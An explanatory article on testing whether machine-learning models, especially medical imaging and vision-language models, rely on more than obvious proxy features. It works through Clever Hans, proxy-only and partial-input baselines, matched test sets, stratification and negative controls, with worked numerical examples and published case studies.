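# Showing that a model relies on more than the obvious proxy feature

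## What the claim says and what would refute it

A machine-learning model learns from examples to predict something, such as whether a scan shows a fracture or which animal is in a photograph. If it does well on new examples, it has found some pattern that goes with the right answer, but its success doesn't show which pattern. A model trained to find disease in scans may be relying on the make of the scanner or the age of the patient, if those happen to go with the disease in the data. Psychologists ran into the same problem more than a century ago with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people questioning him.

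Clever Hans, a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. He seemed to add, read numerals and know the calendar. A panel of 13 experts found no deception, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the tests he then ran in 1904. He showed the horse numerals on cards, sometimes with a questioner who knew the number and sometimes so that nobody present could see the card. Hans got 98% of 42 tests right when the questioner knew the answer and 8% of 49 when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the two men repeated the tests knowing the totals, he got 29 out of 31. The two kinds of test alternated,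 so fatigue could not explain the failures.

To find out what Hans needed from the people around him, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and had the questioner stand where the horse could hear but not see him, then step forward into view. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both sets of tests, so discomfort doesn't explain the gap. (Horse Journals gives the 89% and 6% as results for known and unknown answers, a common mix-up.) The cue was a tiny head movement. Questioners bent forward a little to watch the hoof and unknowingly jerked their heads up at the right tap. Once Pfungst knew this, he could get any answer he liked. When asked for 3 plus 4, Hans tapped 14 times if the questioner stayed bent until the fourteenth tap.

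Some of the tests did not reliably keep cues from Hans. An earlier pair of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner around them. He got 72% of those right, against 24% of the 25 in which he clearly hadn't seen the questioner. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as blind ones, which would make Hans right about half the time with no visible cue. In the calendar tests, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, and it turned out that his keeper, who knew the days in question, was standing nearby.

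In machine learning terms, the right number was the *target*, the thing to predict. The head movement was a *proxy*, a simpler variable that correlates with the target and can stand in for it. Hiding the cards from the questioner broke that correlation. Using the blinders was an early *ablation*, which means removing part of the input or the model and measuring how the output changes.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the same problem in neural networks. A *shortcut* is a decision rule based on a proxy that works on the available data and fails when the correlation changes. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training images always had stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the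 same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by location.

At least three rules fit the original pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test set drawn from the same source can't separate them, however large it is. The network also had no way to learn from the training data which rule its makers intended. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapt an old maxim from animal psychology and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result well enough. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but they don't take it to show that networks lack such abilities.

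### A scanner that predicts disease

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans from two machines, one of which is portable. Staff take the portable machine to patients who are too ill to move, so its patients are sicker.

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Fixed scanner | 60 | 640 | 700 |

The rule "portable means diseased" uses no anatomical information, yet it is right about 240 + 640 = 880 patients, an accuracy of 88%. Calling everyone healthy would get 70%.

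Accuracy depends on how common the disease is and on the chosen cut-off, so medical studies often report the *AUC* as well. This is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one, counting ties as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The data here contain 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. The scanner rule ranks the diseased patient higher in 240 × 640 = 153,600 pairs and ties in the 52,800 where both patients had the same machine. Its AUC is therefore (153,600 + 26,400) / 210,000 = 0.857. Someone who saw only that figure could easily mistake the scanner rule for a decent diagnostic model.

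The numbers are invented, but such situations occur in practice. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting shortcuts, cites earlier work in which the model of scanner strongly predicts hip fracture labels. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a protocol for a study of prostate biopsies, reports that the mix of cancer grades differs between groups of patients whose samples went through different scanners. It warns that the results will look too good if the validation data have the same bias as the training data.

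### Four claims

"The model relies on more than the scanner" can mean several things, and different observations would refute them.

1. **The data hold signal beyond the proxy.** Among scans from the same machine, something in the image still goes with the disease. This is hard to refute outright, since a better model might find what others missed, but repeated failure to beat the scanner rule counts against it.
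2. **The model's score predicts the target beyond the proxy.** This is false if, among scans from the same machine, diseased patients score no higher than healthy ones.
3. **The model's output depends causally on something besides the proxy.** This is false if one can change everything in the image except the traces of the scanner and the score never moves.
4. **That something is the intended feature.** If the intended feature is a lesion, painting it out should change the score. If the score stays put, the claim is in trouble.

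None of these implies the next. In the stars and moons example, every picture contained a shape, but the network used location instead, which shows that a signal can be present in the data without affecting the model's score.

A score can also predict the target beyond the *recorded* proxy when the output depends only on the proxy's true value. Say the hospital's log wrongly lists 50 of the 300 portable scans as fixed, and 40 of those 50 patients are diseased. The log now shows 750 "fixed" scans. A model that only detects the scanner from the image gives a high score to the 50 misfiled scans, of which 80% are from diseased patients, and a low score to the other 700, of which about 9% are. Its score therefore predicts disease well within the "fixed" group, even though the model is only a scanner detector. Recording age in ten-year bands would cause the same problem for a model that can estimate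 age to the year.

The gap between claims 3 and 4 matters most to a patient. Pneumothorax is air around the lung that can make it collapse, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for models that detect pneumothorax. A model that relies on the drain depends on something besides the scanner, and its score may well predict the condition among scans from one machine, but it finds patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. Responding to the right part of the image is not enough either. *Mask of Truth*, a study that hid different regions of medical images from models, warns that a glaucoma model could focus on the correct region of an eye photograph without using the correct feature.

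(The order isn't a strict ladder in the other direction either. A score that wobbles with random image noise depends on something besides the scanner and predicts nothing by it.)

A model that uses more than the proxy may still use the proxy. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, write a pure shortcut as f(x) = g(z), where x is the whole input and z is the part that carries the proxy, so the output depends only on z. Let r be the rest of the input, so that the model computes f(z, r). The model uses more than the proxy if changing r changes the output for at least some inputs. For the model not to use the proxy at all, changing z must never change the output, which is a far stronger property.

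Adding a lesion detector to the scanner rule shows how much these differ. The detector works only on images from the fixed scanner, where it finds 30 of the 60 diseased patients and raises no false alarms. Accuracy rises from 88% to 91%. The combined model certainly uses more than which scanner took the image. But it still calls all 60 healthy patients on the portable machine diseased, and it would call every patient diseased at a hospital that had only portable scanners.

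A network turns each input into a series of *representations*, the vectors of activations at its successive layers. Finding that one of these encodes the type of scanner wouldn't settle whether the network relies on it, because the later layers may not use that information.

### Confounders and mediators

All this assumes that relying on the proxy would be a fault, but that depends on how the proxy came to correlate with the target.

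```
Scanner:  ward -> disease -> lesion -> image
          ward -> scanner -> noise pattern -> image

Grade:    mutation -> tumour grade -> tissue pattern -> image
```

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) defines an arrow from A to B to mean that forcing A to a different value would change the likelihood of B, with all else equal. In the scanner diagram, the ward where a patient lies affects both the chance of disease and the choice of machine. The scanner is a *confounder*, meaning a proxy that influences, or shares a cause with, both the input and the target without being part of the signal of interest. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* gives the example of age in brain studies whose patients are older than the healthy volunteers. Comparing only scans from the same machine blocks the lower route in the diagram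 and keeps the upper one, as the tester wants.

Tumour grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. If a mutation makes tumours grow in a more disordered way, grade is a *mediator*, a step on the path from the mutation to the image. Comparing only tumours of the same grade then removes part of the mutation's real effect on the image, so a model that does badly on that comparison may still have been detecting the mutation's consequences. Drug safety researchers also have to decide which variables to control for. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* considers whether antidepressants taken in pregnancy affect a child's development. It treats the severity of the mother's depression as a confounder, which should be controlled for, and the length of the pregnancy as a mediator, which should not.

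Statistics alone can't show which of these diagrams is correct. Castro and colleagues point out that someone has to know how the data came about. They also describe a third arrangement, the *collider*, which is a common effect of two variables. For example, sun exposure and genetic predisposition both damage skin cells. Among people with damaged skin, the two causes become correlated even if they're unrelated in the population at large, so controlling for a collider can create an association that wasn't there.

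The choice of diagram affects how one reads a March 2026 study of more than 8,000 cancer samples. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that AI systems predicted biomarkers (molecular traits of a tumour, such as a mutation) from microscope images with an accuracy of just over 80%, while tumour grade alone gave around 75%. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked within subgroups, such as only high-grade breast cancers, and they conclude that the models lean on confounding factors. That seems right if a mutation merely tends to occur in high-grade tumours. But if the mutation helps to make the tumour high-grade, some drop would be expected even from a model that works as intended. The 75% matters under either diagram because the pathologist already has the grade, so the model adds about five points of accuracy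 to what grade alone provides.

### How often researchers check

In medical imaging, most don't. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a scoping review from 2024, went through 173 papers published since 2010 and chose 37 for detailed analysis. They conclude that the majority of current machine-learning studies in the field neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. Their abstract puts no figure on that majority. (37 out of 173 isn't the figure: it is the share of papers that the reviewers selected.)

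Subgroup reporting, a related practice, gives some idea of the scale. A team at Osaka Metropolitan University collected 545 studies of commercial medical imaging products and found that 77 of them, or 14%, gave both demographic details and results by subgroup. When the proxy is age, a study that doesn't break down its results by age can hardly show that its model works equally well across age groups, although such a breakdown is not itself a test for a shortcut.

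A shortcut can also go unnoticed in a dataset that many groups use. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports classifying tumours with high accuracy without any information about the tumours themselves. This was likely possible because radiologists chose which two-dimensional slices of each scan to include, and the tumour's class could be predicted from their choices. No other paper that uses the dataset mentions this bias.

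## How well the proxy predicts on its own

A *proxy-only baseline* is a model that gets the proxy and nothing else. Classifying brain tumours without any information about the tumours is an extreme case. In the Warwick study, the baseline used only tumour grade. If the full model can't beat such a baseline, its accuracy gives little reason to think that it relies on anything beyond the proxy. The test is usually easy to run, since many proxies fit in a spreadsheet, and it requires only the full model's scores on a test set.

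### Listing the rivals

The first step is to list everything besides the intended feature that might predict the target. Some of these proxies are in the file metadata, such as the scanner, the hospital, the date and the patient's age. Others, like a chest drain, aren't recorded in any column and have to be identified from domain knowledge. Some proxies would surprise a radiologist. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites work in which demographic attributes could be read from representations of radiology images, and networks can even predict a patient's race from X-rays. Compiling the list also requires finding out how the data were collected, including who chose the images and whether the positive and negative cases came from the same clinics in the same years. The slice selection in the brain tumour dataset would probably be discovered only at this stage.

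Exam questions have different proxies to check. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 7,706 multiple-choice medical questions with images. They checked, among other things, whether the right option was the longest, whether wrong options contained words like "always" or "never", and whether an arrow or label in the image gave the answer away. They treated each match as only a possible giveaway, because an arrow, for example, may just mark the structure the question is about.

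The tester then trains one model on each proxy alone and another on all of them together. The separate scores show which proxies to worry about, but the model being tested has to beat the joint score, which can be much higher than any separate score. Suppose one hospital scans its sick patients on a portable machine and its healthy ones on a fixed machine, while a second hospital of the same size does the reverse. If half the patients at each hospital are sick, the hospital and the machine together predict the disease perfectly, even though neither predicts it better than chance alone.

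### Comparing it with the full model

Both models should be scored on the same test patients, and the report should give the difference between their AUCs with an interval. One way to get the interval is to bootstrap the test set, which means to draw a new sample of its patients with replacement, compute the difference in AUC on that sample, and repeat a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of those differences.

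In the hospital example, the scanner rule has an AUC of 0.857, and adding the detector that finds 30 more diseased patients raises it to 0.907. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.050 is about 0.033 to 0.067. Treating the two AUCs as if they came from separate groups of patients would give 0.018 to 0.082, which is almost twice as wide. The first interval is narrower because the two models agree on 970 of the 1,000 patients, so most of their sampling error is shared and cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other.

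If the baseline ranks patients by the true probability of disease given the proxy, no score that depends only on the proxy can have a higher AUC, even with random noise added. A full model that does better must therefore carry some information about the disease that the proxy lacks. This supports the first two of the four claims, that the data hold signal beyond the proxy and that the model's score predicts the target beyond it. A lower AUC than the baseline's doesn't refute either claim. For example, a lesion detector that ignores the scanner and reaches an AUC of 0.80 does worse than the scanner rule, but it may be exactly what the doctors want.

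The argument holds only if the baseline predicts nearly as well as the proxy allows, and a model that is too simple can predict much worse. Suppose a disease affects 40% of the 200 youngest patients, 40% of the 200 oldest and 5% of the 600 in between. A logistic regression on age can only predict a risk that steadily rises or steadily falls with age, so its AUC is about 0.5. The rule "very young or very old" gets 0.77. An image model that predicts the disease only by estimating age could therefore seem to beat the age baseline by 0.27. Decision trees or a small neural network would avoid this, given enough data.

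Measuring the proxy badly has the same effect. With the 50 misfiled scans from the earlier example, the AUC of the recorded scanner drops from 0.857 to 0.798, so a model that detects only the scanner would seem to outperform the recorded scanner by 0.06.

### Leaving out part of the input

Sometimes the suspected proxy is part of the input itself, such as the wording of a question about a picture. A *partial-input baseline* is a model that gets only that part. The procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) is to choose the part, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set.

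An early example comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. In *VQA* (2015), a network given both the question and the photograph got 57.75% of open-ended questions right. A network given only the question got 50.39%, and always answering "yes" got 29.66%. People got 83.30% with the photograph and 40.81% without it. The question-only network did better than people without the photograph, probably because it had learned which answers were common in the dataset. For example, "2" was the answer to about 26% of the questions with numerical answers. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) describes the next version of the dataset, which paired each question with two similar images that have different answers. All the models tested did significantly worse on it.

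Textual inference has a similar problem. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained models on the hypothesis alone. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, this approach got 69.00% right, compared with 34.28% for always choosing the most common label and 89.3% for the best model of the time that used both premise and hypothesis. It beat the most common label on six of ten datasets, and on one of those it also beat the best published model that used both.

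The way SNLI was made helps explain this. Crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they used certain words more often under one label than another. To find such words, Poliak and colleagues computed p(l|w), the number of times word w appears with label l divided by the total number of times w appears. If p(l|w) is near 1, the word predicts the label without the premise.

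### Medical questions without the image

In recent studies of medical models, researchers often withhold the image from a model that can normally use it, instead of retraining. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 and five other models this way on image quizzes from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Wang and colleagues ran the same test on open models across six datasets.

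| Models and questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, NEJM | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, JAMA | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5, 175 NEJM questions that need the image | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| 13 open-model configurations, six datasets | 62.6% | 54.0% |

GPT-5 got 66.3% of the 175 questions right with the image and 37.7% without it, so it kept 57% of its accuracy. Random guessing would get 20%, so GPT-5 kept only 38% of its margin over chance, (37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20). Correcting for chance also matters for *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which reports that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average over six benchmarks. On the one benchmark made up of yes-or-no questions, a model that got 70% right with images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. The finding is still striking, especially because the models often described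 the missing image in detail.

A model's score without the image also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when they told it that the image was missing and that it should guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark designers often use the first kind of prompt to screen out questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some. GPT-4o got 3.4% on the 175 questions in Gu and colleagues' test because it often refused to answer, so its score doesn't show how well the text alone predicts the answers.

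Training a model on the proxy alone can reveal more of its predictive power than giving the proxy to an existing model. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the answer options and some information about their source, without the question or image. It reached 57.8% on one of six datasets, where chance is 20%. Ordinary models given only the options averaged 29.7% across all six.

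(Both groups also built cleaned benchmarks, and the scores on these need care. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On what remained of a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 15.4% *with* the image, which is below chance. Text-only accuracy on the cleaned set in *MedQA-MM* is 5.2%. Filtering like this seems to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer, and those are not the same as questions whose text gives nothing away.)

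The choice of metric can also mislead. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight systems. A medical language model that received only the text got 55.3%, which beat one multimodal system by 4.6 points (95% interval 2.7 to 6.3) and another by 10.1 (6.2 to 13.7). They computed these as paired differences and resampled whole patients, since one patient can supply several questions. The text-only model got 91.8% on a subset of 452 questions, but the correct answer to all 452 was yes, and the model answered yes to 92.6% of all questions about whether a finding was present. Its *balanced accuracy* across all questions of that type, which is the average of its accuracies on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, was 49.4%, no better than chance.

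### A strong baseline does not convict the model

If the question alone is enough to get most of the answers right, a model could ignore the image, but that doesn't show that it does. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one model on only the hypotheses in SNLI and another on the full pairs. The first was 70% accurate and the second 91%. They then took examples likely to contain give-away wording and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, leaving the hypothesis as it was. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that puts her in a green field, so the new premise put her in the Sahara.

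A model that reads only the hypothesis must give the same answer before and after an edit to the premise. The full model got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right, so it was clearly using the premise. But it got only 42% right when the edit turned a neutral pair into one where the premise implies the hypothesis, so it may still have been relying on the hypothesis's wording in those cases.

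Lotfinia and colleagues found the same in chest X-rays. Four of the systems they tested changed about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped in an X-ray with the opposite label, so those systems do use the image. Three of the four are multimodal systems that scored lower than the text-only model on the 452 questions where every answer was yes.

### A weak baseline does not clear the data

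Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together spell out the label. Neither word predicts the label alone, so premise-only and hypothesis-only models do no better than chance, while a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding the sentences. The real dataset has a milder version of this problem. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.10%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised that to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. One of these had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the extra word "camera". The two don't obviously contradict each other, but children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling, which makes "contradiction" a likely label.

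A baseline tests only the inputs it is given. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about CT and MRI scans, text-only accuracy falls close to chance, and most of the medical models' remaining accuracy comes from choosing "no pathology seen" almost every time. This is good evidence that the tested models can't find the answers in the text, but it doesn't show whether a model that sees the scan uses the lesion or the look a scanner gives its images. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) goes slightly further by testing the answer options alone, with the question, with the image, and with both. The test with options and image can reveal whether an image gives away the answer without the question, but not which part of the image does.

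### Excess separability

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) combines many proxies in one baseline to study whether a benchmark's questions were in a language model's training data. The method compares suspect questions with reference questions that supposedly were not in that data. It trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a representation, to distinguish the two sets using the model's internal activations. The probe might succeed because the model memorized the suspect questions, or because those questions are older, longer or about different topics.

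Braun therefore declares a family of "nuisance" features, which can separate the sets without any memory of the questions:

- the average of the model's word embeddings, taken before it has processed the words in context;
- the frequencies of strings of three to five characters;
- simple counts, such as length, the share of digits and the average word length;
- how predictable the text is to a second language model that hasn't trained on it.

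A classifier of the same type as the probe gets all four joined together. This should be a harder opponent than the best single one, for the same reason as with the two hospitals. If BA is balanced accuracy, the excess separability at layer ℓ is

Δ(ℓ) = BA(probe at layer ℓ) − BA(all nuisance features).

On WikiMIA, a dataset whose two sets come from different periods, the nuisance features alone reach about 0.856, and Braun refuses to draw any conclusion about memory from it. On samples from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large text collection, they reach between 0.490 and 0.521, so those sets are well matched. A separate check on length is to sort the questions into ten length bands, discard some until both sets have the same length distribution, and repeat the analysis.

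Braun tests whether a result could be luck by shuffling the labels "suspect" and "reference" B times and refitting the probe each time. If k shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k) / (1 + B).

Using the largest Δ over all layers as the test statistic can produce far too many false alarms. In simulations with no memory to find, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 3% of the time with 96 nuisance features and 98.8% of the time with 1,200. The classifier had only a few hundred questions to learn from, so its score fell from 0.652 to 0.570 as features were added, and the probe seemed to beat it. A probe can therefore seem better than a baseline that is too flexible for its data, as well as one that is too rigid.

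So Braun reports Δ but tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. Each layer gets a weight w(ℓ), and the weights sum to zero. The nuisance score is the same at every layer, so it drops out:

Σ w(ℓ) Δ(ℓ) = Σ w(ℓ) BA(probe at layer ℓ).

Differences in the text can also produce a pattern across layers. To correct for this, Braun computes the same sum for two groups of reference questions, neither of which the model saw, and subtracts the result as a placebo. Braun ran the test on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on a random part of a benchmark, and one of four runs gave p = 0.0075. But the placebo depends on how the reference questions are split, and it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled results did. Including that uncertainty raised p to 0.0745. The method has therefore not yet detected memory in a real model, even one that saw the questions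 50 times. A success would also show only that the probe predicted better than the features on Braun's list.

### Beer, beans and knees

A *negative control* is a test run where the effect being sought should be absent, so a positive result reveals a fault. It can expose proxies that nobody listed. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling published one in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They trained models to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient abstained from beer or from refried beans (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). They had more than 25,000 X-rays (Food Manufacturing, *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer*). The models could predict both, although neither prediction has any medical basis.

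The researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and to markers of the clinical site. If patients at one clinic eat more refried beans than patients at another, a model that recognises the clinic can predict beans. A model could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove these cues had little success because a model that lost one would learn another it had ignored.

Anyone with a dataset of images can copy the design. Pick a recorded variable that should leave no trace in the image but may differ between clinics or machines, and train the same kind of model on the same images to predict it. If it beats chance, the images contain some proxy channel, and a model trained on the real target could use it too. Whether it does is again a separate question. Shuffling the real labels wouldn't work as a substitute, because shuffling also breaks their link with the clinic, so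 the score would fall to chance however much the image revealed about where it came from. (Shuffled labels are good for catching a different fault, such as test data leaking into training.)

Even an implausible target may be partly predictable from real anatomy. Beer drinking and knee bone size both vary with sex, so part of the beer signal may have nothing to do with equipment. A failure to predict beans would also be weak reassurance, because if patients at every clinic ate them equally often, a model that recognised the clinic perfectly would still do no better than chance.

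## Test sets in which the proxy no longer predicts the target

In a *matched test set*, the positive and negative cases have the same distribution of the proxy. A score that depends only on the proxy has an AUC of about 0.5 on such a set, so a model that clearly does better must be using other information. The tester only chooses which patients to score and doesn't change the model.

In the hospital example, the smallest groups are the 60 healthy patients on the portable scanner and the 60 diseased patients on the fixed one. The tester keeps all of them and draws 60 at random from each of the two larger groups. This leaves 240 of the 1,000 patients, and half of those on each scanner are diseased. The rule "portable means diseased" is now right for 120 of the 240, and its AUC is exactly 0.5. The AUC of the model that adds a lesion detector to this rule falls from 0.907 to 0.625, with a 95%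 interval of about 0.59 to 0.66. The model's score therefore predicts disease beyond what the scanner type predicts, which is the second of the four claims, but much less well than 0.907 suggested.

*Stratification* means computing the AUC separately for each scanner, and it uses all 1,000 patients. The same model gets 0.5 on portable scans, which is no better than chance, and 0.75 on fixed ones. The single figure of 0.625 doesn't show this difference.

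The two methods can also give different results. Suppose a model ranks patients perfectly on each scanner but adds a large bonus to every portable scan. Its AUC is 1.0 within each scanner but only 0.75 on the matched set, because half the pairs in that set compare patients from different scanners, and in half of those the healthy patient gets the bonus and ranks above the sick one. The gap shows that the model uses the proxy as well as a real signal.

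### Matching on several variables

The tester matches patients on the proxies from their list, leaving out any mediators. Exact matching soon becomes impossible as the list grows. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so many diseased patients will have no healthy counterpart with the same combination. A common solution is to match on a *propensity score*, which here is the probability of disease given all the proxies. The joint proxy-only baseline already estimates this probability. Among patients with the same true propensity score, the proxies have the same distribution in the diseased and the healthy, so matching on the score can replace matching on every proxy.

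The order of pairing also matters. Suppose two diseased patients are 70 and 74 years old, two healthy ones are 72 and 60, and pairs may differ by at most ten years. A greedy algorithm that starts with the 70-year-old matches them with the 72-year-old, which leaves no match for the 74-year-old. An optimal algorithm considers all the pairs together and finds two matches. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*, which describes a search for blood markers of delirium after surgery, reports that optimal matching gave more and better pairs than greedy matching.

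The tester then checks the balance. For each variable, the tester can divide the difference between the two groups' means by the standard deviation, and many researchers want the result below 0.1. But every variable can pass this check while a combination of them still predicts the disease, as with the two hospitals that used their scanners in opposite ways. A safer check is to retrain the joint baseline on part of the matched set and confirm that it scores about 0.5 on the rest. Once it does, the tester scores the unchanged model and computes an interval by resampling whole patients. The matched set depends partly on which healthy patients were drawn, so it's worth repeating the draw several times.

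If the target and the proxy are both continuous, there are no groups to balance. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) instead remove people from the test set four at a time until a fifth remain. They preferentially remove people whose combination of target and proxy is more common than it would be if the two were independent. They tried this on 608 people whose fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) had a −0.67 correlation with age. In the final test set, the correlation was close to zero.

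A model that predicted intelligence from brain scans had a lead over chance of 1.95 points on ordinary test sets, but only 0.29 points on the balanced ones (P = 0.06). Its average error rose only slightly, from 4.10 to 4.31 points, but the error with shuffled labels fell from 6.05 to 4.60, probably because the remaining people had more similar scores. Predictions of age, by contrast, held up when the researchers balanced the test set for head motion in the scanner. The average error was 6.49 years, compared with 15.21 with shuffled labels.

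### Hip fractures

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) is the best-known use of matching on a medical image model. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 572 of which showed a fracture, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. A baseline model that used only hospital process variables, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, reached 0.89. Adding the image to these variables did not improve the prediction (P = 0.97).

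The test set had 207 images with fractures. For each one, Badgeley and colleagues picked the most similar image without a fracture, never using the same image twice. They measured similarity with Gower's method, which rescales the difference on each variable to between 0 and 1 and averages the results. They repeated the matching with increasingly long lists of variables.

| Images without a fracture | AUC of the image model |
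|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random, about one per fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables (adds body mass index, pain and a recent fall) | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables | 0.52 |

The random control set shows that a smaller test set with equal numbers of each class doesn't lower the AUC by itself. Matching on age and sex made no significant difference either (P = 0.65), so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the model didn't rely on proxies. After matching on all the variables, the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.46 to 0.58, and Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model was predicting fractures indirectly.

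That is probably right, with some reservations. The interval treats the 411 images in the last set as independent, but they came from only 186 patients, so it is probably too narrow. The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 can't be attributed to symptoms alone, because matching on symptoms also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two main scanners. The model was also weak. It reduced each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and then to ten summary numbers, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. The model had little chance of detecting a thin fracture line, so its failure doesn't mean that hip X-rays contain no usable signal.

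Badgeley and colleagues also re-tested a hip fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random subset and the fully matched one. Gale's model was trained on twice as many images as theirs, with a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3% and labels partly checked by hand. A separate network first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removed markers at the edges, and the classifier then processed the joint at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues can't say which of these differences mattered.

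The Adelaide test was less demanding because the data had fewer variables to match on. But an AUC of 0.99 is unlikely to come from an unrecorded proxy, which would have to separate fractures from non-fractures almost perfectly by itself. In New York, the hospital process variables predicted fractures with an AUC of only 0.89.

### Tumour biomarkers

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) used stratification in the Warwick study of cancer biomarkers, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*. They tested several kinds of model on 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Most of the figures below come from their replies to reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. The training data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and the external data from another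 collection, CPTAC. TP53 is a gene that is often mutated in tumours, and ER is the oestrogen receptor.

| Biomarker and patients | AUC, all grades | AUC within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| TP53, endometrial cancer, TCGA | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53, endometrial cancer, CPTAC | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |
| ER, breast cancer, 717 White patients | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53, breast cancer, a separate model for each grade | 0.84 | about 0.73 |

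The researchers ran the analysis on White patients alone to check whether ancestry explained the drops. They also tried features from TITAN, a network trained on 330,000 slides with their pathology reports, and models that predict all the biomarkers together. Accuracy still fell within subgroups, so the problem doesn't seem specific to one type of model.

Within-grade AUCs of 0.77 and 0.73 are well above chance, so these scores carry information beyond grade. Some of the drop in the last row may also be due to the smaller training sets, since each model saw tumours of only one grade. Another TP53 model did worse on external data, with an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours in TCGA but 0.36 on those in CPTAC, where it tended to rank tumours without the mutation above those with it. Dawood and colleagues point out that TP53 mutations are more common in high-grade tumours in TCGA but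 less common in them in CPTAC. This difference can't fully explain the result, because every tumour in the comparison was high-grade. The model may be relying on finer differences than the recorded grade, or on some other proxy.

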